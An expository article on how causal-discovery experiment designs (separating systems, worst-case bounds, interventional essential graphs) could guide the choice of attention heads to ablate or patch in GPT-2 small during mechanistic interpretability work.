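# Choosing which components of a neural network to ablate or patch so that its causal graph is identified with the fewest interventions

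## Causal graphs, interventions and the parts of a transformer

Causal discovery is the area of statistics and machine learning concerned with finding which variables in a system influence which others. These influences are represented as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Observations alone usually fit several graphs, so researchers also intervene by setting some variables from outside and measuring what changes. They have exact results on how many interventions a graph of a given size requires, and on which graphs a given set of interventions cannot distinguish.

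Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts, and they too rely on interventions. They overwrite a part's activation (the numbers it outputs) during a computation and measure how the network's output changes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that one can measure and manipulate the smallest variables of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. That ought to make networks ideal subjects for experimental designs from causal discovery. In practice, interpretability researchers seldom use those designs to choose their targets, and whether they should depends on how well a network fits the designs' assumptions.

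### Graphs, mechanisms and the do-operation

A directed graph consists of variables and arrows between them. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) if no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. In a causal graph, an arrow from a to b means that a is a direct cause, or parent, of b. For example, in the chain 1→2→3, variable 1 influences variable 3 only through variable 2.

A structural causal model adds the mechanisms. For each variable it has a function that computes the variable's value from its parents and, in most applications, from some noise of its own. For the chain, the equations might be

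X₁ = U₁,  X₂ = 2X₁ + U₂,  X₃ = 3X₂ + U₃

with independent noise terms U₁, U₂ and U₃. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable given its parents, f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · f(x₃ | x₂). One consequence is that X₁ and X₃ correlate in the data as a whole but are independent among samples that share the same X₂.

The do-operation describes setting a variable from outside the system. Under do(X₂ = 5), X₂ = 5 replaces the second equation and the other two stay the same, so X₃ becomes 15 + U₃ whatever the value of X₁. This differs from selecting the passive samples in which X₂ is 5, where we can infer something about X₁ because a high X₁ is one reason for a high X₂. After do(X₂ = 5), we can infer nothing about X₁ from the value of X₂.

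Experimenters often draw the new value at random instead of fixing it. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, write the resulting distribution as f(x₁) · g(x₂) · f(x₃ | x₂), where g, the distribution that the experimenter chose, replaces f(x₂ | x₁). On the graph, this removes every arrow into the target but keeps the arrows out of it, so the chain loses 1→2 and keeps 2→3. Randomising a variable therefore shows which variables it influences but hides which ones influence it, as Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) explain in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*.

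### What passive data leave open

The skeleton of a DAG is what remains after one rubs out the arrowheads. A v-structure is a pattern a→b←c in which no arrow joins a and c. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences in passive data, and by a theorem that Hauser and Bühlmann credit to Verma and Pearl, this happens exactly when the two share a skeleton and their v-structures. The chain has the skeleton 1–2–3 and no v-structure. Three graphs fit that description:

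- 1→2→3
- 1←2←3
- 1←2→3

No amount of observational data on independences can distinguish between the graphs 1→2→3, 1←2←3 and 1←2→3. The remaining orientation, the v-structure 1→2←3, can be distinguished from these three because 1 and 3 are independent but become dependent when we condition on 2.

Randomising variable 2 separates the three graphs in a single experiment, because only variable 3 responds in the first graph, only variable 1 in the second, and both in the third. Randomising variable 1 is less reliable. If the true graph is 1→2→3, both other variables respond and the graph is identified, but under either of the other two graphs nothing responds, so the experiment can't distinguish them. *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) works through a chain of this kind with no passive data. In the numbering used here, an experiment on 3 rules out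 any arrow leaving 3 and shows that an arrow joins 1 and 2, in one direction or the other. A second experiment, on 2, identifies the rest of the graph. Starting with variable 1 would have identified the whole graph in one experiment, but only by luck, since the same choice fails if the chain runs the other way.

This kind of reasoning relies on four assumptions. Acyclicity means that no sequence of causes leads from a variable back to itself. Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from exact cancellation or determinism. Finally, interventions are assumed to be perfect: each sets its target to a value independent of the target's causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. A soft intervention instead changes how a variable depends on its causes without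 removing the dependence. A transformer's forward pass (one run of the network on one input) is acyclic by construction, but the other three assumptions are open to dispute.

### The transformer as a causal model

Today's language models use the transformer architecture. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens.

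The parts communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the original token vectors and everything that the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. A head or MLP block reads the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding its output back in. The heads of one layer run in parallel, so none of them reads what another has just written. If xᵢ is the stream that reaches attention layer i and hᵢⱼ is the j-th head of that layer, the attention layer changes the stream to

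xᵢ + hᵢ₁(xᵢ) + hᵢ₂(xᵢ) + …

and the MLP block then adds its own term.

A transformer translates directly into a structural causal model. The variables are the outputs of its components, where a component is any part one chooses to treat as a single variable, and the mechanisms are the functions learned in training. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes out a small network in this form and notes that it has no internal noise. The input determines every activation, so the only randomness comes from drawing different inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an arrow wherever one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, any earlier component is a candidate parent of any later one. But under Geiger and colleagues' definition,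 a candidate is a parent only if there is some setting of all the other variables at which changing the candidate changes the later component's output.

A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat the term as operational, because the circuit researchers find depends on how they construct the graph, select edges during the search and score the result.

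### GPT-2 small and the indirect object task

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in total. Researchers name each head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is a head in the tenth layer. If the variables are the heads alone, with the MLP blocks folded into the connections between them, there are 10,296 pairs. In 792 of these, both heads are in the same layer, so no arrow is possible. That leaves 9,504 possible arrows, all with a known direction.

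The standard test case for this model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task is indirect object identification. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the network should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, measures success. Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

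Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Three of these heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are "name movers", which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, make the correct answer less likely. The researchers left the MLP blocks untouched and counted a head at each token position as a separate node. This choice affects any count of interventions, because 144 heads become 2,160 variables on a 15-token prompt. The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it because they can compare their results with so much earlier work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent example, gives the model's accuracy as 79.7 per cent, presumably on the stricter test that the right name must beat every other token.

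### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. (A third option is the activation from a randomly drawn input.) An average over ordinary task prompts would still reflect the presence of a repeated name, because every such prompt contains one. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, and did so separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

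Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one from a run on a different, chosen input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three forward passes. The first runs the network on a clean prompt and stores the activations. The second runs it on a corrupted prompt, here the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right answer flips. The third runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation restored from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda did this for each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn, averaging over 500 prompts.

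Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, as they did, goes by the name of denoising, and it tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising goes the other way: it copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour survives. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the noising effect of a component n on a score L is

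L(clean prompt | do(n ← n's value on the corrupted prompt)) − L(clean prompt)

which is the do-operation from the chain, with a borrowed value in place of a random one.

Noising and denoising can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that needs correct input from both A and B. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one alone has no effect. They also warn that patching can only find components that handle the difference between the two prompts. A head that only detects that a name should come next does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

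To compare heads and prompts, researchers usually normalise the score:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it restored the clean behaviour in full. Suppose the clean prompt scores 3.5 and the corrupted one −3.5. If restoring a certain head lifts the corrupted run to −2.1, the recovery is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2. If restoring another head lowers it to −4.2, the recovery is −0.1, the kind of result one would expect from a head that works against the right answer. Asiaee clips the fraction to the range from 0 to 1, which suits the statistical bounds in that paper but records the second head as having no effect at all.

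Wang and colleagues also used path patching, a finer operation that changes what a head passes to certain later components and leaves its other outgoing connections unchanged. Path patching intervenes on arrows in the causal graph, which a do-operation on a variable cannot do because everything downstream of the variable receives the new value.

### Three things that "fewest interventions" can mean

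In causal discovery, an experiment sets one chosen group of variables, the intervention target, from outside and records all the others, over as many samples as needed. Reducing the number of experiments can increase the total number of variables set across them, and vice versa. The first design below sets seven variables one at a time. Hyttinen and colleagues construct the second and third for the same number of variables. Each design ensures that, for any two variables, some experiment sets exactly one of them.

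| Intervention targets | Experiments | Variables altered in total |
|---|---|---|
| {2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {7} | 6 | 6 |
| {2,6}, {3,6}, {4,7}, {5,7} | 4 | 8 |
| {2,4,6}, {3,4,7}, {5,6,7} | 3 | 9 |

Which count of interventions matters depends on what is being studied. *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* (2017) assigns a cost to intervening on each variable and minimises the total, with smoking as its example of something hard to impose on people. Overwriting one more attention head in a network takes almost no extra work, but the number overwritten still matters because a heavily altered network may no longer behave like the original. Asiaee makes a related point about swapping randomly chosen parts of a network's state between runs, which is a far more severe test when each part is swapped with probability 0.5 than with probability 0.1.

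The compute needed for interventions depends on the number of forward passes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives the usual accounting, in which exact patching needs one intervention per component per prompt. For 144 heads and 500 prompts, that makes 72,000 patched runs, which is manageable, but the number becomes unmanageable with smaller components and larger models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

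A forward pass takes about the same compute however many components it alters, so altering many at once can reduce the number of passes needed. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) replaces whole sets of heads in one pass, even when they lie in different layers. Eberhardt and colleagues show that N variables need N − 1 experiments in the worst case if each experiment sets only one variable, but only ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 if each may set any number. For the 144 heads, that is 8 experiments instead of 143, or 4,000 passes instead of 71,500 at 500 prompts per experiment. The total number of head replacements rises from 143 to at least 436, by Hyttinen and colleagues' formula. The eight experiments also require recording the activations of every head they do not set, whereas the usual patching score uses only the final logits. A forward pass already computes these activations,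 so recording them takes memory but no extra passes.

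## How many experiments fix a whole causal graph

One way to choose intervention targets is to select them all before the first experiment, in a way that guarantees the results will identify the graph whatever its structure. A paper by Eberhardt and colleagues, first published in 2005, works out how many experiments this takes in the worst case. Its companion, *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004), covers the case where each experiment sets only one variable. When the targets are chosen in advance, the experimenter needs no hunch about which variables matter, can run the experiments in any order or all at once, and knows from the start how many there will be.

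### The setting

Suppose the causal graph over N variables is an unknown DAG. The experimenter initially knows nothing about the arrows, but may assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no sample selection bias. In each experiment, the experimenter picks some variables and randomises them independently of one another, which cuts every arrow into them. An oracle (a hypothetical, always correct source) then gives every conditional and unconditional independence in the altered system.

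This oracle can replace a very large number of independence tests. Two variables have an arrow between them if they stay dependent no matter which other variables one conditions on. For two of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the other 142 heads form 2¹⁴² possible conditioning sets, or about 5.6 × 10⁴². Search algorithms check far fewer when the graph is sparse. But Eberhardt and colleagues warn that on dense graphs these algorithms tend to be unreliable with real data, because each test uses only a small part of the sample. The bounds below therefore count experiments, not the samples or forward passes that each experiment needs.

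Even so, the designs need far fewer experiments than the textbook method of varying one possible cause while holding everything else fixed. For N variables with M possible values each, that method can take N(N − 1)/2 · M^(N−2) experiments in the worst case. Eberhardt and colleagues give the example of ten genes, each with a high, medium or low level of expression, for which the textbook method would need at least 295,245 experiments and their own design needs nine.

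### Three kinds of test

An experiment gives different information about two variables i and j depending on which of them the experimenter sets. In the table, "dependent" means that i and j are dependent whichever other variables we condition on.

| Experimenter sets | Name of the test | If i→j | If j→i | If no arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only i | directional | dependent | independent | independent |
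| neither | adjacency | dependent | dependent | independent |
| both | zero-information | independent | independent | independent |

A directional test that sets i shows whether i→j exists. If it doesn't, there may be an arrow j→i or no arrow. An adjacency test shows whether there is an arrow but not its direction. One test of each kind is enough to determine whether i and j are connected and in which direction. Two directional tests are also enough, one setting i but not j and the other setting j but not i. An experiment that sets both variables gives no information about the pair, because it cuts any arrow between them.

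So every pair needs at least one experiment that sets exactly one of its two variables. Hyttinen and colleagues call this the unordered pair condition. The stricter ordered pair condition requires tests in both directions for every pair, and it matters when there may be hidden common causes. A family of sets that meets the unordered condition for all pairs is called a separating system, and mathematicians were studying these systems in the 1960s without causality in mind. One passive run tests adjacency for all pairs at once, so most of the difficulty in designing a set of experiments is in finding a small separating system.

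### One variable at a time

If each experiment sets one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to fix the whole graph for any N above 2. The experimenter sets each variable except the last in its own experiment, in any order. Each pair then has at least one directional test, because only one variable is left out. Each pair also has an adjacency test from any experiment on a third variable, except the pair {1, 2} when N = 3, which has two opposing directional tests instead.

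N − 2 experiments can fail to identify the graph. Suppose that they set every variable except A and B, and that A and B are both direct causes of all the others. The experiments show that an arrow connects A and B, but not which way it points. Either direction keeps the graph acyclic and implies the same independences in all of these experiments, so only an experiment that sets A or B can determine the direction.

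Choosing each target based on earlier results doesn't help. Eberhardt and colleagues prove this with a game against an opponent who hasn't yet committed to a graph. Whichever variable the experimenter sets, the opponent makes it an effect of all the variables not yet set, so the experimenter learns nothing about the directions among those that remain. A passive run doesn't reduce the total either, if it counts as an experiment, because it reveals which pairs have arrows, and any two single-variable experiments also reveal that.

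This design takes 143 experiments for the 144 heads, so an ordinary sweep that patches each head in turn includes enough experiments, provided it records the other heads as well as the output. The count also assumes no hidden causes. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that when there are latent variables and selection bias, N − 1 single-variable experiments can fail and N are necessary in the worst case.

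### Any number of variables at a time

If an experiment may set any number of variables, binary numbers give the most economical design. Each variable gets a different label made of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each experiment. A 1 means that the experiment sets the variable and a 0 that it leaves the variable alone. The three-experiment design for seven variables shown earlier, from Hyttinen and colleagues, comes from these labels:

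| Variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiment 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every label is different, so any two variables differ in at least one digit, and the experiment for that digit sets one variable but not the other. For example, experiment 1 sets neither variable 3 nor variable 7, so it shows whether there is an arrow between them. Experiment 2 sets both and shows nothing about that arrow. Experiment 3 sets only variable 7. If the two variables are dependent in experiment 1 and independent in experiment 3, the arrow must be 3→7.

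The label 111 is missing from the table because a variable with that label would be a target in every experiment, so every arrow into it would always be cut. The experimenter could never tell whether, for example, variable 7 was a cause of it or had no connection to it. An eighth variable therefore needs a fourth experiment, which can be a passive run.

No other label causes trouble. Given two different labels, it may be that each has a 1 where the other has a 0, and then the pair has opposing directional tests. Otherwise, all the 1s of one label are also 1s of the other. The label with more 1s still has a 0 somewhere, unless it is all 1s, and the experiment for that digit sets neither variable and so provides the adjacency test. This means that K experiments can handle 2ᴷ − 1 variables. The smallest K that is large enough for N variables is

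⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is the bound of Eberhardt and colleagues, and in the worst case no smaller number will do. With fewer experiments, either two variables share a label, so that no experiment ever separates them, or some variable is a target every time. The 2004 paper had got only as far as showing that three joint experiments are enough for five variables and four for six. The general formula gives three for both.

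The 144 heads require eight experiments, because seven can handle only 127 variables and eight can handle up to 255. Even if the labels contain as few 1s as possible, the equations of Hyttinen and colleagues imply that every experiment sets 54 or 55 heads, more than a third of the model's total.

### Why the complete graph is the worst case

These counts have to cover every possible graph, and the hardest is the complete graph, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. When arrows are missing, the resulting independences often reveal the directions of other arrows, for instance through v-structures. A complete graph has no v-structures, so any direction that the experiments don't show can be inferred only from acyclicity. Eberhardt and colleagues add that the worst case also requires the experimenter to be unlucky and intervene on effects before their causes, so that each experiment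 cuts many arrows and reveals few.

An experiment that sets k of the C variables in a complete graph tests the direction of k(C − k) pairs. This number is largest when k is half of C. For 144 heads, setting 72 of them tests 5,184 of the 10,296 pairs, or just over half. The directions within each group of 72 are still unknown, and the next experiment can at best halve both groups. Repeated halving shrinks the largest group from 72 to 36, 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which takes eight experiments in total, including the first.

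Most graphs need fewer experiments than this. If passive data have already narrowed down the graph, the number depends on the largest group of variables in which every pair is joined by an edge of unknown direction. Eberhardt conjectured this in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (2012), and Hauser and Bühlmann later proved it. Eberhardt and colleagues also say that the bounds don't apply when prior knowledge rules out some of the graphs. In a transformer, the order of the layers provides such knowledge.

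### At most k variables at a time

An experimenter may be unwilling to set 55 heads at once but comfortable with eight. For experiments that set at most k variables, with k less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k

and describe it as both sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Their design has two stages. The experimenter splits the variables into N/k blocks of size k and sets every block but one, each in its own experiment. This separates any two variables in different blocks. To separate variables in the same block, the experimenter then repeatedly halves the blocks, which takes log₂ k experiments. Half a block is only k/2 variables, so each experiment can deal with two blocks. For 144 heads and k = 8, there are 18 blocks. The first stage takes 17 experiments and the second takes 9 × 3 = 27, making 44.

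The design is sound, but it isn't the best possible. Hyttinen and colleagues go back to the labels. The number of variables that an experiment sets is the number of 1s in its row of the table, so experiments can be kept small by choosing labels with few 1s. With K experiments there is one label with no 1s, K labels with a single 1, and K(K − 1)/2 labels with two. If K is at least 17, these are enough for 144 heads. One head is never a target, K heads are targets once, and the remaining 143 − K are targets twice, so that the total number of settings is

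K + 2(143 − K) = 286 − K

With at most eight heads per experiment, K experiments have room for 8K settings. The 286 − K settings needed must fit in that room, so K must be at least 31.8. With 32 experiments, 254 settings are needed and there is room for 256, an average of 7.94 heads per experiment. With 31, 255 are needed and there is room for only 248, so at least one experiment would have to set nine heads. Using fewer than 17 experiments doesn't help, because some labels would then need three or more 1s, which increases the total number of settings.

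An average below eight is useful only if no experiment is much larger than the others. Hyttinen and colleagues give an algorithm that spreads the 1s so evenly that experiment sizes differ by at most one variable. The design needs no extra passive run, because no head is a target more than twice, so any two heads are both left alone in at least 28 of the 32 experiments.

So 32 experiments are enough, and the claim that 44 are necessary is wrong. The mistake is in the second stage of the proof, which assumes that an experiment can separate heads in only two blocks at a time. An experimenter can instead set one head from each of eight blocks, which separates each of those heads from the seven others in its block, or 56 new pairs in total. Halving two blocks at a time takes three experiments to separate as many pairs. Finishing all 18 blocks the new way means setting seven heads from each, or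 126 in total, which takes 16 experiments. With the 17 from the first stage, that makes 33, which is far below 44 and one more than the minimum.

An erratum on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, which lists Eberhardt's publications, states that the theorem is incorrect, that the bound is only sufficient, and that the necessary bound is in his 2013 paper with Hyttinen and Hoyer. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) likewise describes the logarithmic bound as tight and the bound for limited targets as an upper bound. But the original paper's abstract still calls its bound "necessary", so a reader who takes the formula from there will overestimate the minimum by more than a third in this example.

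*Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) shows that when the size of the targets is limited, a strategy that adapts to earlier results but involves no randomness can do no better in the worst case than a separating system. For any such strategy, some ordering of a complete graph forces its experiments to form a separating system. For 144 heads and targets of at most eight, the worst-case minimum is therefore exactly 32 experiments, even with adaptation.

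The table compares designs for the 144 heads. The row for 20 heads comes from the same equations, and the last column assumes 500 prompts per experiment.

| Most heads set at once | Experiments | Heads set in total | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 143 | 71,500 |
| 8 (2005 design) | 44 | 352 | 22,000 |
| 8 (2013 design) | 32 | 254 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 15 | 294 | 7,500 |
| 55 | 8 | 436 | 4,000 |

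Going from one head per ablation to eight removes 111 of the 143 experiments, while going from eight to 55 removes only 24 more. Researchers who distrust very large joint ablations can therefore avoid them and still keep most of the saving.

### Choosing targets at random

All of these lower bounds assume an opponent who either knows the list of targets before choosing the graph or builds the graph as the experiments proceed. Hu, Li and Vetta (2014), in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery*, consider this unrealistic, because a system's causal relations exist before anyone experiments on it. They show that an experimenter who picks targets at random can use far fewer experiments, even if the opponent knows the probabilities.

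The argument is easiest to follow for a complete graph, where the variables have a single causal order. Observation without intervention has already shown that every pair is joined by an arrow. The experimenter tosses a coin for each variable and sets those that come up heads. In causal order, the coin tosses form runs, such as three set variables followed by two unset ones. The experiment shows the direction between any set variable and any unset one. It also gives the direction between two set variables a and b in different runs, because some unset variable u lies between them in the order. If a→u and u→b, then b→a would create a cycle, so the arrow must be a→b. The same reasoning works for two unset variables in different runs, so only the directions within each run remain unknown.

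The longest run among N coin tosses is usually about log₂ N long. The experimenter can then apply the binary labels inside all the runs at once, which takes about log₂ log₂ N more experiments. For 144 variables, a simple coin-toss calculation gives a roughly three-in-four chance that the longest run has at most eight members, in which case three more experiments are enough. The total is then one passive run and four experiments, compared with eight for the fixed design. Hu and colleagues extend the result to all graphs, with an expected number of experiments that grows no faster than log log N, and show that some graphs need that many.

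Randomness helps much less when each experiment can set only a few variables. In a complete graph, the edge between two variables that are adjacent in the causal order could point either way without creating a cycle, so only an experiment that sets exactly one of them can determine its direction. If the 144 heads formed a complete graph, they would contain 72 such pairs with no head in common, and the experimenter would have to set at least one head from each pair. This would take at least 72 experiments with one head each, or nine with eight heads each, however the targets were chosen. Shanmugam and colleagues prove the general bound of N/(2k) experiments for N variables with at most k set at a time, and describe a random strategy that needs on the order of (N/k) · log log k. For single-variable experiments, Hu and colleagues report an earlier result by Eberhardt that the expected number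 still grows in proportion to N in the worst case.

Typical graphs need far fewer experiments than the worst ones. Hu and colleagues also study random graphs, in which each possible arrow is present independently with the same probability. For these graphs, the expected number of experiments doesn't depend on the number of variables. They simulated graphs of up to 15,000 variables at four densities, with 1,000 graphs for each combination of size and density. Passive data alone gave the direction of most arrows, and the largest group of variables in which every pair was joined by an arrow of unknown direction had only nine members. None of the graphs would have needed more than five experiments, and nearly all would have needed one or two.

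This is because random graphs contain many v-structures, which passive data can orient. Hu and colleagues expect the same of any realistic graph. A transformer meets this expectation even if its heads are densely connected. No arrow can join two heads in the same layer, so if both influence the same later head, the three form a v-structure. If all 9,504 possible arrows among the heads of GPT-2 small were real, each would belong to a v-structure of this kind, and an oracle's report on passive data would be enough to orient them all.

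An experimenter who can accept some errors needs even fewer experiments. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) analyses single-variable experiments in which each variable is targeted with a fixed probability, and bounds the fraction of arrows left without the right direction. In dense random graphs with N variables, this fraction shrinks on average in proportion to 1/N, so when N is large, experimenting on a random subset of the variables gets nearly all the directions right. In sparse random graphs, the paper shows only that the average stays below a constant. The guarantee requires that setting a variable noticeably shifts the distribution of everything downstream of it, but unlike the worst-case counts, it still holds when there are hidden common causes.

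## Which graphs remain indistinguishable after a set of interventions

A design that fixes all its targets in advance has to allow for the worst possible graph, so it may include experiments whose results the experimenter could already have worked out. Instead, the experimenter can keep track of which graphs still fit the data and choose each target to rule out as many of them as possible. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey, describes several methods of this kind and notes that repeating an uninformative intervention may not settle the remaining edge directions. Choosing targets well requires knowing exactly which graphs a given set of experiments can't distinguish. Hauser and Bühlmann worked this out for perfect interventions, assuming no hidden common causes.

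### When two graphs are equivalent

For a DAG D and an intervention target I, the intervention graph D⁽ᴵ⁾ is D without the arrows that point into members of I. A family of targets lists all the targets used, with the empty set ∅ standing for passive observation. For example, the family {∅, {2}} means passive observation plus one experiment on variable 2.

Two DAGs are interventionally equivalent under a family of targets if they can produce the same collections of distributions, with one distribution for each target. Within a collection, a variable must depend on its parents in the same way in every experiment that does not intervene on it.

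Nobody could compare all possible distributions directly, but Hauser and Bühlmann prove that it is enough to compare graphs. Suppose the family is conservative, which means that for every variable, at least one experiment leaves it alone. Two DAGs are then equivalent exactly when

- they have the same skeleton,
- they have the same v-structures, and
- for every target I in the family, their intervention graphs have the same skeleton.

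The first two conditions are the ones for passive data, so only the third depends on the experiments. For the chain 1→2→3 and the two other graphs that fit the same passive data, the intervention graphs keep these edges:

| Graph | Edges left after setting 2 | Edges left after setting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1→2→3 | 2–3 | 1–2 and 2–3 |
| 1←2←3 | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| 1←2→3 | 1–2 and 2–3 | 2–3 |

All three entries for setting 2 are different. The last two graphs have the same entry for setting 1, so they are equivalent under {∅, {1}}.

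The same reasoning works for longer chains. If a chain of N variables has no v-structures, all its arrows point away from a single source, so there are N candidate graphs, one for each possible source. Setting a variable shows whether it is the source or whether the source is to its left or right. An experimenter can therefore find the source in a chain of 144 variables with at most seven single-variable experiments, by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the remaining section. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) uses chains to show how much it can help to choose each target using earlier results. If all the targets are chosen in advance, they must include at least one end of every edge, which means 72 experiments for 144 variables.

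### Why every variable must sometimes be left alone

An experimenter with a non-conservative family of interventions can know less about the graph than someone who only observed, because some variable has its incoming arrows cut in every experiment. The binary design rules out the all-1s label for the same reason. For example, if there are two variables and the only experiment sets variable 1, the results are the same whether the graph is 1←2 or has no arrow. Observational data would distinguish these two graphs.

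Adding either a passive run or an experiment on variable 2 makes the family conservative and identifies the graph. Under a conservative family, experiments can split a Markov equivalence class into smaller classes but never merge two classes. Researchers studying neural networks can easily make a family conservative, because running the prompts once with no ablation supplies the passive data.

### Summarising what is still open

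An equivalence class may contain too many graphs to list. Hauser and Bühlmann represent it with one graph, the interventional essential graph, which has an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every graph in the class and an undirected edge where the direction varies. If an experimenter sets variable 1 in the three-variable chain and neither of the other variables changes, the essential graph is 1←2–3.

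An edge gets a direction whenever some target contains exactly one of its ends. That direction may then determine others. If we know 1→2 and no edge joins 1 and 3, the edge between 2 and 3 must point to 3, because 1→2←3 would be a v-structure that we would have found in passive data. In general, an arrow's direction is fixed if reversing it would create a v-structure, destroy one or close a cycle. To find the essential graph of a given DAG, one finds an arrow whose direction is not fixed by these rules or by a target, makes it undirected, and repeats until none remain.

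Removing the directed edges from an essential graph leaves separate undirected pieces. Knowing the edge directions in one piece doesn't help determine those in another, so the experimenter can plan for each piece separately and intervene on variables from all of them in the same experiment. Each piece is chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more variables has an edge joining two variables that aren't next to each other in the cycle. Some problems that are very hard on general graphs, such as colouring with the fewest colours, are easy on chordal ones.

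### Choosing the best single variable

Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, turn the essential graph into two rules for choosing the next target. The first, OptSingle, finds the variable whose experiment leaves the fewest undirected edges in the worst case:

1. For a variable v, list the sets of undirected neighbours that could be its parents. Any two of these parents must have an edge between them, or they would form a v-structure with v. The possible sets are therefore the cliques among v's neighbours (groups in which every pair has an edge), including the empty set.
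2. For each set, construct one DAG in which v has those parents, and work out the essential graph after setting v. One DAG is enough because all DAGs that give v the same parents lead to the same result.
3. Note the largest number of undirected edges that any of these sets would leave.
4. Do this for every variable and choose the one with the smallest number.

For the three-variable chain, setting 1 could leave one undirected edge, while setting 2 always leaves none, so the rule picks 2.

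OptSingle optimizes only the next experiment, so it can require an extra one overall. Hauser and Bühlmann give an example with nine variables where two experiments are always enough if the experimenter starts with variable 3. OptSingle starts with variable 5, and for one of the possible graphs it needs three experiments. OptSingle's running time can also grow exponentially with the size of the largest clique.

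### Choosing the best set of variables

The second rule, OptUnb, can choose a target of any size, and it aims to shrink the largest undirected clique, whose size is written ω:

1. Colour the variables so that no undirected edge has the same colour at both ends. To do this, take the variables in a suitable order and give each the first colour that none of its neighbours has. On a chordal graph, this uses exactly as many colours as the largest clique has members.
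2. Set every variable that has one of the first ⌈ω/2⌉ colours, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. Update the essential graph and repeat until every edge has a direction.

The experiment gives a direction to every edge between a colour that was set and one that was not. Any clique that is still undirected has all its colours in one half, so it has at most ⌈ω/2⌉ members. Repeated halving identifies the graph in at most

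⌈log₂ ω⌉

experiments after the passive data. In the worst case, no other method needs fewer. Whatever the target, the causal order of the largest clique may happen to put all the members that were set before all those that were not. The experiment then reveals no directions within either group, and the larger group has at least ⌈ω/2⌉ members.

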